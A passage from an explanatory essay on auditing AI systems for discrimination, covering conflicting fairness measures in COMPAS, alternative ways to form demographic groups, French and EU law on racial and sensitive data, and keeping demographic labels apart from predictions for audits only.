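Here Ŷ is the system's decision and S is the person's group. Nobody can calculate either side without knowing S. But knowing S may not settle the argument, because different measures can conflict. COMPAS, a tool that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than White ones, but other researchers found that a high score was about equally reliable for both.

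An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in group A will reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in group B. In each group, a tool flags 70% of the people who will reoffend, and 70% of the people it flags do reoffend. In group A it flags 500 people, 150 of them wrongly, which is 30% of those who will not reoffend. In group B it flags 200 people, 60 of them wrongly, which is 7.5%. An auditor needs the categories to discover this difference, but cannot determine from the numbers which kind of equality matters more.

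Poor labels can also hide discrimination. Benthall and Haynes point out that the race data in the COMPAS audit came from a county sheriff's office, and that the debate mostly ignored how the office had decided each person's race. Suppose a bank approves 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from another of the same size. If the records assign 10% of each group to the other, the measured rates become 58% and 42%, and the measured gap is 16 points instead of 20.

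### An alternative that does not start from race

Benthall and Haynes want to avoid both entrenching racial labels, which were made to rank people, and ignoring racial inequality. Their method looks for segregation first and derives the groups from it:

1. Record features that influence how others assign a race, such as appearance, class and national origin. Appearance could come from photographs.
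2. Add these up for each neighbourhood.
3. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the combination of features that varies most between neighbourhoods.
4. Score each person on that combination and divide people at a threshold.
5. Use the resulting groups in place of race when testing or correcting a system.

The groups would differ from city to city and change as segregation changed. In Recife, they would not depend on the categories on American forms. They might also reveal a divide that no census records.

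Benthall and Haynes did not build or test the system, and they acknowledge that the groups it finds may not correspond to race. If neighbourhoods differ mainly by income, the method could put a Black lawyer in the same group as her wealthy White neighbours. An audit that used these groups might then miss an employer who rejected her because she was Black. The method also needs photographs and family origins, which many people would find more intrusive than a question about race. If a bank used the new groups for years, they could become fixed categories themselves.

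Their more modest recommendation, which is easier to adopt, is that anyone who stores a racial label should also record who assigned it, when, and in what circumstances. This is the dated report described earlier, and it would let auditors treat a sheriff's label differently from a person's own answer.

### Why one method will not suit every category

The segregation method would work badly for gender, because American neighbourhoods are often segregated by race but not by gender. In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, Wang uses this contrast to argue that researchers who apply a fairness method designed for one kind of identity to another should have to justify doing so. But some methods, such as comparing wages, make sense for race, gender and disability alike.

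Other methods fail in ways that are easy to overlook. One widely used test for stereotypes takes sentences such as "Women should not be in the STEM fields" and swaps in every other group, which produces "Asians should not be in the STEM fields". That sentence is offensive, but it does not match the usual stereotype of Asians in the United States, which is that they are good at maths. A model's response to it would reveal little about the prejudice that Asian Americans face.

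People who don't fit the main categories also need different treatment for race than for gender. Wang notes that counting a multiracial person in two racial groups can be informative, while counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman can be harmful, because the term means that neither category fits. An audit that compared only Black and White Americans would also have excluded more of the population in 2023 (about 11%) than one that compared only men and women (1–2%).

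American law also sets different rules for different identity categories. When the government classifies people by race, courts ask whether it has a compelling reason and has used the narrowest means. When it classifies them by gender, it needs only an important reason to which the classification is substantially related. The main federal law against age discrimination at work protects people 40 and older, so an audit that compares workers over 60 with everyone younger puts protected workers in their 40s and 50s in the wrong group. A developer therefore cannot apply the same audit to every category stored in a single "identity" field.

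### France as a test

Researchers in France can detect some discrimination without official racial categories. In 2007 the country's Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity may use facts such as a person's name, birthplace or previous nationality, but may not be based on race or ethnic origin. Researchers may still ask people how they see themselves or how they think others see them.

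For a study that France's labour ministry published in 2021, researchers sent employers matched job applications and found that applicants with North African-sounding names were about a third less likely to hear back. In a 2017 report by the Defender of Rights, France's official anti-discrimination body, 80% of young men whom others saw as Black or Arab said police had stopped them in the previous five years, compared with 16% of other respondents. For policing, how others see someone may be a better category than ancestry, because officers act on what they see.

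These methods miss some cases of discrimination. Matched applications can catch an employer who reacts to a name, but they would not have caught the American hospital tool, which relied on past spending. Parents' birthplace identifies the children of immigrants but not the grandchildren, and it classifies Black families from Guadeloupe, a French territory in the Caribbean, as having no immigrant origin. In 2025 the French census began asking where people's parents were born, and several unions and rights groups urged people not to answer. Supporters of the question wanted better evidence of discrimination, while opponents feared the state was beginning to sort citizens by origin.

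The French experience suggests starting AI audits with matched tests, which require no information about real users. But an auditor who suspects a problem like the hospital tool's will still need to know which groups people belong to.

### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban took effect in February 2025, with exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets and for some police work. It does not cover gender or age, though other rules in the Act apply to some systems that infer them. It also does not cover a chatbot that guesses someone's religion from typed messages. Benthall and Haynes's method might fall under the ban if it grouped individuals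 by race using photographs.

As passed, the Act also lets providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit, process specially protected data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They may not pass the sensitive data to others, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and postponing the rules for high-risk ones, so the 2024 text may be out of date on both points.

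Typed messages fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It generally bars companies from processing data on traits such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation without explicit consent or another specific legal ground. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that this protection covers information that reveals such traits indirectly. A chatbot's stored guess that a user is gay would therefore probably be protected too.

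The GDPR also gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. In 2025 the same court applied this right to a transgender man from Iran. Hungary had granted him asylum because of his gender identity but registered him as female. The court ruled that the authority had to correct an inaccurate entry and could ask for reasonable evidence, but not proof of surgery. The court judged accuracy by the register's purpose, which was to identify him.

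This right is easier to apply to a stated fact than to a guess. If a company records a user as "70% likely to be Catholic", it might argue that the estimate was reasonable even if the user was never Catholic. The user could also object to the company holding the guess at all. Rights vary outside Europe. California lets consumers correct inaccurate personal information, which it defines to include inferences that a company uses to build a profile.

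### Keeping a category for audits only

A system can use the item X and a person's own choices to predict what that person wants, without using the demographic description D. Auditors can hold D separately and check whether the system's errors are larger for some groups. Obermeyer and colleagues took a similar approach to repairing the hospital tool. They used race to find the bias, then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost. The new version reduced the bias by 84% without using race to score patients.

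Meta, Facebook's parent company, has tried something similar with ads. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, it agreed to compare the people who saw a housing ad with those eligible to see it, by sex and estimated race, and to adjust delivery when the two groups differed too much. Meta estimated race from surnames and where people lived. The targets covered most housing ads. By the end of 2023, the difference was to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of those ads by sex and for 81.0% by estimated race. Advertisers never saw the estimates. Here sex and estimated race did affect which housing ads people saw, but only to correct a measured gap. The court's supervision was due to end in June 2026.

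Leaving D out of the prediction does not guarantee that D has no effect. Facebook's software skewed job ads by race without a race label, because other data carried much of the same information. The separation stops a company from deliberately serving users a stereotype, but the audit has to catch stereotyping that comes from other data. The separation also loses some accuracy, since demographics usually improved predictions a little in the experiments by Sorensen and colleagues.

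Small groups are harder to audit. Suppose 75% of users in one group are satisfied with an assistant's advice, compared with 80% of other users. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual statistical threshold, an auditor would need about 1,100 people from each group. An auditor could easily find that many women in Britain, but in Bangladesh would have to recruit about one in nine of the 10,000 hijra the government counts. Interviews with a few dozen would be more realistic, and would probably reveal problems that a satisfaction score would miss.

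The auditor must also ask people for their category. A company could invite volunteers to describe themselves in their own words, tell them what the answers are for, and store the answers where the assistant cannot read them. Volunteers may differ from other users, though. Where a truthful answer about caste or sexuality is dangerous, even storing it separately is a risk, and matched tests with invented users would be safer.

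An assistant can still use what a user chooses to tell it. If Lúcia asks for help planning a Pentecostal wedding, the assistant should take her church into account because she has made it part of the request. If she asks the next day for advice on a bakery loan, her church has no obvious bearing on the answer, and an auditor could check whether Pentecostals were getting worse advice than Catholics.
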